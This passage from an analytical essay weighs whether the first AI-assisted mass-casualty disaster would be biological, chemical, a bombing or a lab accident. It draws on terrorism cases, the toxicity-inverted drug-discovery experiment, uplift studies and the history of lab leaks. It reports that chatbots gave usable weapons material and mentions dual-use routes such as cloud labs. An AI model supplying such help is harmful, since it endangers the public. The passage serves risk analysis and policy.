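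He had a handler and a medical degree, but he seems not to have had a usable weapon when the police stopped him. This is normal for ricin plots. Alexe cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, generally because the perpetrators' ricin was crude and very impure.

### What attackers have used chatbots for

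There is much more evidence of attackers using chatbots for conventional weapons. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research centre in The Hague, has identified at least 11 terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) opens with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police allege that he may have used AI to plan it.

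Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works on terrorists' use of the internet, has a longer list of 30 cases in which AI helped terrorist plots, with more than 70 deaths in total, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). The average is between two and three deaths per case. If the total is only slightly above 70, no single case can have killed 100 people.

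The list includes a car bomb that exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, days after the arrests in the ricin case. The police found no connection between the two. The NIA says the bomb killed 11 people. It alleges that one of the accused used ChatGPT for research on building a rocket, as Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) reports. ETV Bharat's *Red Fort Blast Case* (2026) describes the attempt to build the rocket as separate work that came before the car bomb. If the chatbot helped only with the rocket, those 11 deaths, roughly a sixth of the list's total, would have happened without it. Two of the accused deny any part in the conspiracy, and in mid-November the court was still hearing arguments about whether to frame charges.

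The total of 70 therefore counts deaths in cases where somebody used AI, and AI could have caused far fewer. Tech Against Terrorism also tested 27 models with almost 2,500 dangerous requests. About a third of the answers contained usable material, but nobody tested whether a real plotter would have done better with it.

Interviews with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, suggest that some fighters find chatbots useful. A researcher, Dr Juelich, held nearly 60 interviews with 27 former members, according to NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs*. They described training sessions on getting useful answers from chatbots, and one former commander said, "We used it a lot!" ICCT, which also discusses the research, says the group used chatbots to make its explosives more powerful and to improve its tactics.

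Boko Haram had been making bombs for years before it had access to chatbots, and its members seem to have used AI to get better at a familiar kind of attack. We should expect this if AI mostly changes what people can do and not what they want. That is mildly reassuring about biology but less so about AI in general, because bombs have killed more than 100 people at once many times, and a bombing that AI made possible or deadlier could reach that number before any biological attack does.

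Suppose one terrorist bombing a year kills at least 100 people, and AI makes a real difference to one such bombing in 50. That would give a 2% yearly chance of an AI-assisted mass-casualty bombing. Righetti puts the baseline chance that anyone makes and releases a virus as a weapon at about 1% a year, and many of those releases would fail to start an epidemic. The one in 50 is a guess, and an experienced bomb-maker may rarely need a chatbot. But anyone who thinks a biological disaster will come first has to believe that AI makes that much difference to bombings less often, or that it will soon make a far bigger difference to biological attacks.

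### Many small attacks and a few enormous ones

The sizes of disasters often follow a heavy-tailed distribution, which means that the chance of an event larger than a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the size increases. Extremely large disasters are therefore rare, but much less rare than we would guess from ordinary ones.

A heavy tail does not guarantee that the largest events cause most of the deaths, because that depends on how quickly events become rarer as they become deadlier. Suppose 100 attacks kill ten people each, for 1,000 deaths in total. If attacks that are ten times as deadly are only five times as rare, 20 attacks will kill 100 people each and four will kill 1,000 each, so the deaths at each level rise from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. If they are 20 times as rare, the deaths fall from 1,000 to 500 to 250, and the smallest attacks cause the most deaths.

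For biological attacks, contagion could put most of the expected deaths in the largest events. The table shows 1,000 imaginary attacks.

| Kind of attack | Number of attacks | Deaths in each | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed or harmless | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Small poisoning or release | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Large local attack | 9 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Epidemic | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The attacks kill about 1,000 people each on average, but the typical attack kills nobody, and the single epidemic accounts for 99.8% of the deaths. Someone who saw 50 of these attacks, picked at random, would have a 95% chance of missing the epidemic and about a 60% chance of seeing no large local attack either. Someone who saw neither would probably conclude that biological attacks kill less than one person each on average.

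Based on the table, the first attack to kill anyone would be a small one 90% of the time, and the first to kill at least 100 people would be a large local attack 90% of the time. Yet nearly all the expected deaths come from the epidemic. The most likely first event, the most likely first mass-casualty event and the greatest danger can therefore be three different kinds of attack.

AI could change the most common attacks a great deal without changing the expected harm much. If it doubled the number of small and large local attacks in the table, expected deaths would rise by 2,250. If it raised the chance of an epidemic by a tenth, they would rise by 100,000. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to affect the number and success of terrorist attacks more than their severity, but they acknowledge that the increase in harm could be much larger than they think, particularly for biological terrorism.

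The weak point of this reasoning is the one in 1,000 figure in the bottom row, which isn't based on data because nobody outside a government has caused an epidemic that killed many people. The conclusion holds even if the true chance is much lower, since the epidemic would account for most of the expected deaths unless its chance were below about one in 440,000. But that is also a reason for suspicion, because almost any tiny probability will dominate the calculation if the imagined death toll is large enough. Anyone who relies on this reasoning needs separate evidence that a small group could start an epidemic at all, and that evidence has to come from studies of the skills and materials involved, not from a count of poisonings.

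### Would a small attack be a warning?

The four rows of the table also describe different activities, rather than more and less successful versions of the same one. A ricin poisoning can't turn into an epidemic, however successful it is. That limits what we can learn about a large attack from a small one.

An event is good evidence for a claim if it is much more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that AI has made it possible for a small group to cause an epidemic. The chance of a toxin attack in the next few years might be 60% if AI has made this possible and 50% if it hasn't, because people attempt such attacks anyway. Seeing one should raise our estimate only from 10% to about 12%. Now suppose the police find that a group with no expert members has used AI to produce a dangerous contagious virus, but has failed to release it. If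 the chance of that was 20% if AI has made such epidemics possible and 2% if it hasn't, our estimate should rise from 10% to about 53%, although nobody was hurt.

The number of victims is therefore a poor guide to how worried we should be. The agent the attackers chose, the steps they completed and what they could not have done without AI are better guides. For example, there have been more than 40 ricin plots since the late 1970s, and none led to an epidemic.

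Some small attacks are a good warning of larger ones. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Matsumoto came nine months before its attack on the Tokyo subway. The cult already had the weapon and the will to use it, so it only had to repeat the attack in a more crowded place. A small toxin attack could likewise be a warning of a larger one, especially if the attackers were still free.

Small attacks might also provide evidence about motive. The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that violent people may not want to use biology. That objection would weaken if several attackers with no previous interest in biology turned to toxins after talking to chatbots. But someone who wants to poison a particular person, or even a crowd, may not want to start an epidemic that could reach their own family.

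A clumsy attack could also lead people to underestimate the risk from AI. If a man with a chatbot makes a useless batch of ricin, commentators may conclude that AI is no help with biological weapons, but his failure would be weak evidence about what a trained virologist could do with a better model.

A small attack is also not certain to come first. In the table, one in 100 fatal attacks causes an epidemic, so there is a 1% chance that the first fatal attack would also be the worst. People trying to start an epidemic have no reason to poison somebody beforehand, and their early failures might go unnoticed, as Aum's releases did in 1990. If a government waited for a small biological attack before preparing for a large one, the small attack would usually come first, but the government might learn very little from it.

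## Chemical weapons as an earlier route

The first AI disaster to kill 100 people could also be a chemical attack. An attacker doesn't have to keep a chemical agent alive, and chemical weapons have killed far more than 100 people at once in recent decades. No confirmed biological attack has killed that many since the Second World War.

### Attacks by governments

In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons, killing between 3,200 and 5,000 people by most estimates. On 21 August 2013 Syria's government fired rockets filled with sarin into Ghouta, a suburban area outside Damascus. The Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the attack killed more than 1,400 civilians in four simultaneous strikes. Some other estimates are in the hundreds, still well above 100.

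Both governments had resources that no terrorist group has had. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that Syria declared 26 sites connected with its chemical weapons, and that more than 100 others may have been involved. Aum Shinrikyo, with far more money and training than most terrorists, killed 14 people in its worst attack. As far as anyone knows, nobody outside a government has killed 100 members of the public with a chemical weapon. (More than 900 people died at Jonestown in Guyana in 1978, most of them from poison, but they belonged to the cult that poisoned them.) So Halabja and Ghouta show that a chemical attack can kill hundreds of people, but not that a small group could kill that many.

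The next chemical attack on that scale may well come from a government. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* in November 2026, Britain accused Russia of using riot-control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine and expressed concern about reports of chemical weapons in Sudan. But a government that already has chemists and munitions would gain little from a chatbot, so AI might make no difference to its attack. The same would be true of a group that stole finished weapons. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that international inspectors found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons in Syria in May 2026.

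### How the two routes compare

| | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Trained chemists; written instructions help more than in biology, but practice still matters | Trained microbiologists; more depends on practice |
| Materials | More victims generally require more of the agent | A contagious pathogen multiplies by itself, but a dangerous strain is hard to get |
| Legal controls | A treaty with 193 member states and international inspectors | A treaty without inspectors, plus national rules on dangerous pathogens |
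| Chance of detection beforehand | Probably higher, because of purchases, fumes and accidents | Probably lower, because the work can look like ordinary research |
| Ceiling on deaths | Thousands in the worst attacks so far | Possibly millions if the agent is contagious |
| Time until people notice harm | Usually minutes or hours | Usually days or weeks |

The entries on detection are judgements, since hardly anyone has caught a serious biological plot to compare with the chemical ones.

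Setting the threshold at 100 deaths makes it more likely that a chemical attack would come first. An attacker who wants to kill 100 people doesn't need a pathogen's ability to kill millions, and he would still have to produce the pathogen and keep it alive.

The speed of a chemical attack could also affect which event people recognise as the first AI disaster to kill many people. Doctors and police would probably know within a day that somebody had released a poison, whereas after a biological release, doctors might spend weeks treating what looked like a natural outbreak.

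### 40,000 molecules in six hours

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, ran the best-known experiment on AI and chemical weapons. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against such weapons had invited the company to give a talk on how its technology might be misused, which its scientists had never considered. Their software proposed new molecules and scored them, rewarding useful biological effects and penalizing predicted toxicity. For the experiment, they changed the software to reward predicted toxicity instead.

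*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) reports that drug-discovery software proposed, in less than six hours, 40,000 molecules that met the scientists' threshold. They included VX, one of the most toxic nerve agents, and other known chemical weapons, none of which were in the training data. Many of the new molecules were predicted to be more toxic than these. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the team needed only open-source data, a little programming and a 2015 Mac.

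The software predicted that these molecules would be toxic, but nobody made them to test the predictions. A search for the highest scores also tends to pick out molecules whose toxicity the software has overestimated. Suppose, using invented figures, that it examines a million molecules, 1,000 of which are extremely toxic. If it identifies all 1,000 but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest, its list will contain about 21,000 molecules, and only about one in 21 will be extremely toxic. Urbina and colleagues did not measure how many of their 40,000 were mistakes. An attacker would still have to work out how to make one of the molecules, get the ingredients, produce enough without poisoning himself and deliver it to his victims.

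Terrorists also don't need a new poison. In *A different shade of grey*, a reply published about five weeks after the paper, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable because plenty of chemical weapons already exist. That is a good argument about terrorists, who have generally failed to make or deliver existing ones, but it is less convincing about governments, which might want a chemical that detectors and control lists miss.

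As far as anyone knows, the paper influenced policy more than weapons. In a set of slides titled *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins, the company's chief executive, lists later contacts with the White House, the FBI and several other government bodies. He says the team censored itself, and the journal's editor and reviewers then removed more details. He also asks whether the team should have published at all.

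### What the chemical weapons inspectors say about AI

Since 2022, AI has become more useful for the next step, working out how to make a chosen molecule. In 2025, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, asked 15 experts to study this and other uses of AI. They published their findings as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The experts say that people trying to make chemical weapons illegally have traditionally struggled to get the tacit knowledge, ingredients, specialised equipment and suppliers they need. AI can now shorten the planning and reduce the skill required. Some of the AI tools are free to download, and some companies sell access with little or no check on the customer's identity. But people using these tools still have to get the ingredients and equipment.

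Automated laboratories could change that. Customers of a "cloud lab" send instructions over the internet, and machines at the company's site run the experiments. The report cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations offering such services. A customer who designed a chemical with AI and had a cloud lab make it might never buy or handle the ingredients, so a government that monitored purchases would see only part of the activity. But the laboratory would have a record of the order and could refuse it. An attacker would have to deceive a company that employs chemists, which may be harder than buying materials from a shop.

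The report's 16 recommendations include that the OPCW keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical work, draw up warning signs of misuse, and use AI to find dangerous chemicals that the treaty's lists leave out. The experts acknowledge that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. It can warn software companies and advise governments, but its inspectors' powers cover chemicals and the places that make them.

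The experts based these judgements on published research and 26 presentations, and did not test whether AI helps anyone make a weapon. Some officials are more definite. At a London conference in October 2026, Cassandra Simmons-Brown, a senior US defence official, said that "super intelligent systems" and other new technologies were "rapidly lowering traditional barriers" to chemical weapons, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*. In its statement the following month, Britain was more cautious, saying only that AI could change the nature and prevalence of the threat.

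### Tests of chemical uplift

Researchers have published much less about AI's help with chemical weapons than about its help with biological ones. AI companies usually set a single threshold for both, so when a company announces that a model has reached it, readers can't tell how much the model helps with chemistry. There also seems to be no published trial in which novices did chemical laboratory work with and without AI.

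The most useful comparison so far is Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 527 people to plan imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Those assigned to chemistry or biology had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Each played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties.

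Some participants had only the internet. Others used an unreleased Amazon model from the start, and a third group wrote a plan without the model and then used the model to improve it. Experts graded all the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The next table covers the plans that involved AI.

| | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Model's instruction rated at least as good as an expert's | 69% | 19% |
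| Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | 11% | 7% |
| Estimated chance of mass casualties | 11% | 2.6% |

Technical and operational experts gave separate estimates, and the table shows the lower of the two groups' averages. The experts thought the chemical plans were about four times as likely as the biological ones to cause mass casualties. But people had used the model for both kinds of plan, so this gap is evidence that chemical attacks are easier, not that AI helps more with them.

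To measure AI's contribution, the researchers compared these plans with ones people had written using only the internet. The model did not improve the science in the chemical plans. It helped people revise the practical side of an existing plan, but not enough to meet the study's standard for a material benefit. The biological plans benefited least. Only the radiological plans met the standard, and Amazon says they no longer did after it added safeguards and repeated the test.

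A gain counted only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. Smaller benefits could therefore have gone unrecognised. The study also covered only one model, and Amazon ran the tests itself. Still, it provides no evidence that AI already helps novices much more with chemistry than with biology.

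The 11% figure also calls for caution because nobody carried out any of the plans and "casualties" normally includes the injured. Aum's subway attack would have passed the study's threshold many times over, but it killed far fewer than 100 people.

### Why attackers might choose something else

Governments restrict many of the ingredients of known chemical weapons, and OPCW inspectors check military and industrial sites around the world, as the organisation explains in its contribution to *Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026). These controls make an attack harder, but they can't keep every poisonous chemical out of reach, because industry uses too many. In 1984, a leak from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The OPCW's experts mention cyber threats to chemical facilities among the new dangers. If AI enabled a cyberattack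 that caused a similar leak, the first AI disaster to kill many people could be chemical without involving a chemical weapon.

Making a nerve agent can also kill the person who makes it. In the laboratory trials, wrong advice from AI models slowed the novices down, but a similar mistake with a highly toxic chemical could kill the attacker and end the plot. Better models would reduce this danger, though an attacker couldn't easily tell in advance whether to trust the one he was using.

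A group that has made a lethal chemical must still expose many people to a lethal dose. In the Tokyo subway attack, roughly one person died for every 400 injured. AI might help plan the release, but practising it would remain difficult because large-scale tests of a poison are likely to attract attention.

These obstacles matter more because people who want to commit a massacre have simpler weapons. Gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015. An attacker could use guns or explosives to kill 100 people in one place, but would have no such substitute for a contagious pathogen if the aim were to kill millions. Chemical weapons may still attract people who want to cause a particular kind of fear, as Aum's attack did. But even if AI made chemical attacks easier, many violent people would have little reason to switch to them.

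If equal numbers of people attempted the chemical and biological attacks in Amazon's study, and the experts' estimates were right, the first attack to cause mass casualties would be chemical about four times in five. But an attack is an AI disaster only if AI made a difference. Suppose AI is decisive in one in ten successful chemical attacks and half of successful biological ones, because biological attacks are harder to carry out without help. A biological AI disaster would then have about a 54% chance of coming before a chemical one. Both shares are guesses, and nobody has yet published a test that could measure them.

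## Accidental release from research speeded up by AI

Unlike a chemical or biological attack, an accident doesn't require somebody who wants to kill, and it can begin with a scientist trying to develop a vaccine. AI could make an accident more likely by letting scientists do more experiments with a dangerous pathogen, do them faster, or try alterations they would not have thought of. The pathogen might then infect a worker, or escape through the air, the drains or a sample that somebody wrongly thought was dead.

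Nobody seems to have reported an accidental release in which AI played a part. But ordinary laboratory accidents have probably killed more people than bioterrorists have.

### The record of escapes

Reports of laboratory leaks go back to 1901. Of the 70 reported up to 2024, 56 led to cases in the community and 29 killed at least one person. The table lists five of the best-known events since 1977 and a recent death that may not belong with them.

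| Event | Known infections | Reported deaths | Did it come from a laboratory or factory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, China and the Soviet Union, 1977 | Worldwide epidemic | Estimates vary widely | Almost certainly, but nobody knows how |
| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | 96 | 66 officially, perhaps many more | Yes |
| Venezuelan equine encephalitis, Venezuela and Colombia, 1995 | At least 100,000 | About 300 | Probably, but some researchers have doubts |
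| SARS, Singapore, Taiwan and China, 2003–2004 | 13 | 1 | Yes |
| Brucellosis, Lanzhou, China, 2019 | 10,528 | None | Yes |
| Pneumonia, Irkutsk, Russia, 2026 | 1 | 1 | Not established |

H1N1 influenza reappeared in 1977 after 20 years' absence. Flu viruses keep changing in nature, but this one closely resembled strains from around 1950, so it had probably been kept in a freezer since then. *Lab Leaks*, in the London Review of Books, gives an escape during a Chinese or Russian vaccine trial as the most likely explanation. This fits the finding that many samples of the virus were sensitive to temperature, a trait typical of research on live vaccines. The illness was mostly mild, but a flu that spreads around the world almost certainly kills far more than 100 people.

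Workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and nobody replaced it. The machines ran for several hours and blew anthrax over the neighbourhood. Witnesses put the death toll at about 105, and one article mentioned as many as a thousand, but the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, so we can't tell whether the accident killed 100 people. The plant was producing anthrax for weapons, so the accident is a poor guide to the risks of ordinary research.

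The 1995 epidemic involved a virus that mosquitoes carry between horses and people. The virus was genetically identical to a strain that laboratories in the region used to prepare diagnostic tests, and researchers had already found live virus in one such preparation. Many investigators concluded that it had escaped from a laboratory. Some reconsidered after very similar viruses caused outbreaks from 2000 onwards, far from any laboratory that worked with them. Those outbreaks suggested that the virus might persist almost unchanged in nature.

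Accidents have therefore probably killed at least 100 people twice in the past 50 years, compared with no biological attacks on that scale by anyone outside a government. This is about 4% a year. Both accidents happened in the first 20 years of the period, but if two events fall at random within 50 years, both will land in the first 20 about 16% of the time. The lack of another since 1995 could reflect better safety or just luck. (If COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is still in dispute, there has been no such lull.)

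After the 2003 epidemic, SARS escaped from laboratories at the two highest of the four biosafety levels. A student in Singapore caught it from samples that should have contained only West Nile virus. A researcher in Taiwan caught it after he failed to clean up a spill properly because he was in a hurry to travel. In Beijing, scientists apparently relied on an unverified solution to kill the virus, and four people at their institute caught it independently. One of them infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five others. The authorities quarantined at least 747 people and stopped the Beijing outbreak at 11 cases.

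The Lanzhou leak infected far more people. A factory that made brucellosis vaccine for animals used expired disinfectant, and the wind carried contaminated waste gas to nearby neighbourhoods. Brucellosis normally kills 1% to 2% of patients, which would have meant 105 to 211 deaths. Officials reported none, perhaps because the factory used a weakened vaccine strain.

The Irkutsk case shows how hard it can be to establish basic facts. Darya Shipilova, a 28-year-old employee of a plague research institute, died on 2 October 2026. A local official first said she had possibly died of plague, according to a PBS report summarised by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Rumours spread that she had dropped a test tube, but Russia's health watchdog said the institute had found no evidence of an accident (Khaleej Times' *Dozens quarantined in Siberia after plague institute lab worker dies* (2026)).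 The regional governor later said she had community-acquired pneumonia and ended the emergency measures (Meduza's *Siberian governor announces ‘all-clear’ following death of Russian plague research institute employee* (2026)).

Russia told the World Health Organization (WHO) that tests had found no plague. Fakti reports that the WHO still considers the cause unknown and has found no sign that anyone else caught the illness. The Ukrainian news agency UNN, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the WHO asked Russia for more information five times and that inspectors had warned the institute about safety for years (UNN's *The Russian Federation refused to disclose data to the WHO* (2026)). The death prompted a BMJ article on the history of laboratory leaks, and the article's summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* mentions a "potential death from plague". Because plague is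 unconfirmed, the case should not count as an escape unless better evidence appears.

### How often accidents happen

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) draws on journals, databases and news reports. It records 309 infections among people working in laboratories, eight deaths and 16 escapes, or about one every 16 months. Half of the infections were with a common kind of salmonella, and 109 of those came from a single outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories across 38 US states. Only three infections involved pathogens from the most dangerous group, so the total is weak evidence about accidents that could kill many people.

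The true numbers are probably higher. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues counted 712 infections between 2000 and 2024 in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*. Their period is only about three years longer, so most of the increase probably comes from finding more reports. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. The Week's *Lab leaks have happened before, and probably more often than you'd think* cites a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention count of 11 laboratory infections in six years.

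To calculate a rate per experiment from these counts, we would need to know how many experiments the laboratories did, which nobody seems to record. We would also have to decide what counts as an accident. The journalist Alison Young explains in The Naked Scientists' *Lab leaks* that relatively few incidents infect the person handling the pathogen, and even fewer infect people outside the laboratory.

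### A simple model

The expected number of escapes each year is the number of risky experiments multiplied by the chance that each one leads to an escape:

*expected escapes = experiments × escape rate per experiment*

Suppose, for illustration, that laboratories around the world do 100,000 risky experiments a year. If one in 1,000 causes an infection or a breach of containment, and one in 100 of those reaches the community, the escape rate is one in 100,000 experiments, or about one escape a year. AI could raise or lower either the number of experiments or the escape rate.

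| What AI does | Risky experiments a year | Escapes per 100,000 experiments | Expected escapes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubles the experiments | 200,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Doubles the experiments and halves the escape rate | 200,000 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Replaces 30% of the experiments with computer predictions | 70,000 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Doubles the experiments, many of them by less experienced staff | 200,000 | 1.5 | 3 |

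Doubling the number of experiments doubles the risk of an accidental release unless safety improves by the same factor. If AI increased the number of experiments tenfold, the escape rate per experiment would have to fall by 90% to keep the risk the same.

Most escapes kill few people or none, so the risk also depends on how severe each one is. If one escape in 50 kills at least 100 people, a mass-casualty accident would happen about once in 50 years at the rate in the first row of the table. AI could double that risk without causing more escapes if it led scientists to work with pathogens that were twice as likely to cause a deadly outbreak. The 1977 virus was relatively harmless partly because many older people already had some immunity to it, but nobody would have immunity to a truly new pathogen. AI has so far designed complete genomes only for viruses that infect bacteria, but scientists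 could also use it to choose which changes to make to a known human virus.

AI's effect on the escape rate is harder to guess. Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69% of the infections they found to procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, and another 16% to needlesticks, spills and splashes. Robots can't catch diseases, and they don't skip steps because they are in a hurry. If robots prevented four-fifths of escapes, laboratories could do five times as many experiments at the same total risk.

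But several of the worst accidents had little to do with clumsy handling. At Sverdlovsk nobody replaced a filter, at Lanzhou the disinfectant had expired, and in 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in England through a damaged drain. A faster laboratory would put more strain on equipment like this. In other cases people mistook live microbes for dead ones. In the Cutter incident of 1955, an American company sold polio vaccine that still contained live virus, which paralysed 164 people and killed ten. AI could help by spotting an overdue inspection or an untested method of killing microbes. It could also recommend a bad method, much as the models in the Active Site trial confidently recommended the wrong materials.

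There seems to be no published study of whether AI has made laboratories safer or more dangerous.

### What AI has speeded up so far

The clearest evidence that AI can speed up laboratory work comes from harmless chemistry. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper way to make proteins. The model designed experiments, robots ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. OpenAI says the system tested more than 36,000 different reaction mixtures in six rounds. According to R&D World, this needed little human intervention and took six months, which works out at about 200 mixtures a day.

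*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the system cut the cost per gram of protein by 40% compared with the best previous method and raised the amount of protein per litre by 27%.

The system made a fluorescent green protein using the protein-making machinery of cells, but no pathogens or living cells, so nothing in the experiment could infect anybody or reproduce. Because the 36,000 mixtures were harmless liquids that a machine put into tiny wells, we shouldn't count each one in the model as a risky experiment, such as a person growing a virus in a high-security laboratory.

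Research on dangerous pathogens would probably speed up less, because much of it consists of waiting for cells to grow, caring for animals and following safety procedures. Suppose reading, planning and writing take up 30% of a project and AI halves that time. The project then takes 85% as long, and the same team can do about 18% more projects. If the team already uses its secure laboratory every day, it may not be able to run additional experiments.

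Scientists use AI for pathogen research. Anthropic found, for instance, that they had used Claude for work on bird flu and orthopoxviruses, but this doesn't seem to have led to more experiments. Robots that could handle such viruses safely would increase the number of experiments much more than a chatbot that helps with grant applications.

### Could an accident come first?

The case for an accident is that scientists don't face most of the obstacles that a terrorist would. They already have the training, the equipment and the pathogen, and they do this work every day. Righetti estimates that few people try to make a virus as a weapon and that nearly all of them would fail. New laboratories add to the risk with or without AI. The Hindustan Times' *The plague may have escaped from a lab in Siberia* reports that laboratories for dangerous pathogens are multiplying around the world.

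However, relatively few laboratories work with pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and those that do have trained staff, sealed rooms and filtered air. Unlike a terrorist, who hides what he is doing, a laboratory that notices an accident can isolate the worker and trace contacts before the disease spreads. In Singapore, officials traced 84 contacts of the infected student and found no further cases. But this works only if somebody notices the accident in time and the institution admits it. The Soviet Union blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat, and a Russian president acknowledged the truth only 13 years later.

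By a rough estimate, AI would not have to change pathogen research very much for an accident to be as likely as an attack. Suppose that without AI, accidents killing at least 100 people would happen at a rate of 2% a year, half the rate of the past 50 years. If AI led to 10% more risky research of the same kind, the yearly risk of such an accident would rise by 0.2 percentage points. Righetti puts the baseline chance that somebody releases a virus as a weapon at about 1% a year. If AI raised that by half, and one release in five killed at least 100 people, the yearly risk of such an attack would rise by 0.1 points. All of these inputs except Righetti's are guesses, and a model that could help novices through the whole project would add much more risk from attacks than from accidents.

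It is much less clear that anyone would call the accident an AI disaster. If AI increased research by 10%, about one escape in 11 would not have happened without it, but nobody could tell which one. Investigators would find a broken filter or a contaminated sample and reasonably blame that. The case for blaming AI would be strong if the laboratory's records showed that a model had proposed the altered strain that escaped, or the treatment that failed to kill it, but weak if a model had only drafted the grant application.

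## Tracing an outbreak to an attacker and to AI

AI's role in an attack could be as hard to establish as its role in a laboratory accident. Investigators would have to determine whether the outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and who caused it, before they could ask whether it would have happened without AI.

| Question | Evidence that helps | Why the evidence may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
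| Was it natural, accidental or deliberate? | Samples from the first patients, maps of early cases, signs of genetic engineering, threats | Many outbreaks start unnoticed, and an unaltered natural strain carries no sign of engineering |
| Who caused it? | A genetic match to a laboratory's stock, purchases, witnesses, intercepted messages | Several people may have had access, and some clues may be false |
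| Would it have happened without AI? | Conversations with AI models, laboratory notes, the attacker's skills and earlier failures | Nobody can observe what the attacker would have done without AI |

The locations of cases can be enough to reveal a release. At Sverdlovsk, the anthrax cases formed a line downwind of a military plant, according to Hindustan Times. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a report on US biodefence from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists four signs that an outbreak may be deliberate: a new or engineered agent, unusual symptoms, a credible threat, and unusual patterns of illness among people, animals and plants. But a virus that has just passed from animals to people can also be new and behave oddly, and an attacker can use a common microbe. Health officials at first blamed food handlers for the Rajneeshees' salmonella outbreak, and took about a year to learn that it was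 deliberate.

### The anthrax letters

The 2001 anthrax letters should have been fairly easy to trace. Notes in the envelopes announced the attack, the FBI had some of the powder, and only a limited number of laboratories kept the strain.

Mauroni (2026), who worked at the Pentagon at the time, recalls in *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax* that many people there first suspected al-Qaeda, with little reason beyond its attack on the United States a month earlier. The FBI investigated American biodefence scientists, including Steven Hatfill, an expert on biological weapons. Hatfill was innocent, and the government paid him a large settlement after he sued. In 2008 Bruce Ivins, by then the main suspect, died by suicide before prosecutors had charged him, so no court ever tested the evidence against him. The FBI closed the case in 2010 and concluded that he had acted alone, according to Homeland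 Security News Wire's *25 Years After Amerithrax*.

Investigators found rare genetic variants among the spores in the letters, compared them with samples from many laboratories, and traced them to a flask that Ivins looked after. But other scientists had access to the flask or to material from it. In 2011, a National Academies committee that reviewed the science reported that the spores in the letters were consistent with those in the flask, but that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where they came from.

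The case against Ivins therefore depended heavily on ordinary detective work. War on the Rocks (2019) lists his motive, opportunity, history of mental health problems, access to the spores and behaviour that suggested guilt. The conclusion may well be right, but investigators took nearly seven years to reach it, after a false accusation, even though everyone knew from the start that the attack was deliberate.

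### The origin of COVID-19

Experts still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, mainly about whether the virus passed naturally from animals to people or escaped during research in Wuhan. Many specialists in the evolution of viruses favour a natural origin, while several intelligence agencies consider a research-related origin more likely. The CIA reached that judgement in January 2025 with low confidence, and the FBI holds it with moderate confidence. The US Department of Energy and Germany's foreign intelligence service also favour it, according to Common Dreams' *Open the Files*, an opinion article that argues for a laboratory origin. "Low confidence" means that an agency considers its evidence thin, so these judgements are closer to informed guesses than to findings.

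The Belfer Center says that tracing an outbreak requires early samples, a clear picture of how the agent emerged and spread, and reference material for comparison. Investigators of COVID-19 were short of all three. The virus had reached several continents by the time the World Health Organization declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. It arrived in the United States at the height of the flu season, and early patients seemed to have flu, so doctors had little reason to keep their samples. The WHO largely failed to get early data and samples from China. China's secrecy is weak evidence about the origin, because a government might want to hide either a laboratory accident or a badly regulated animal market.

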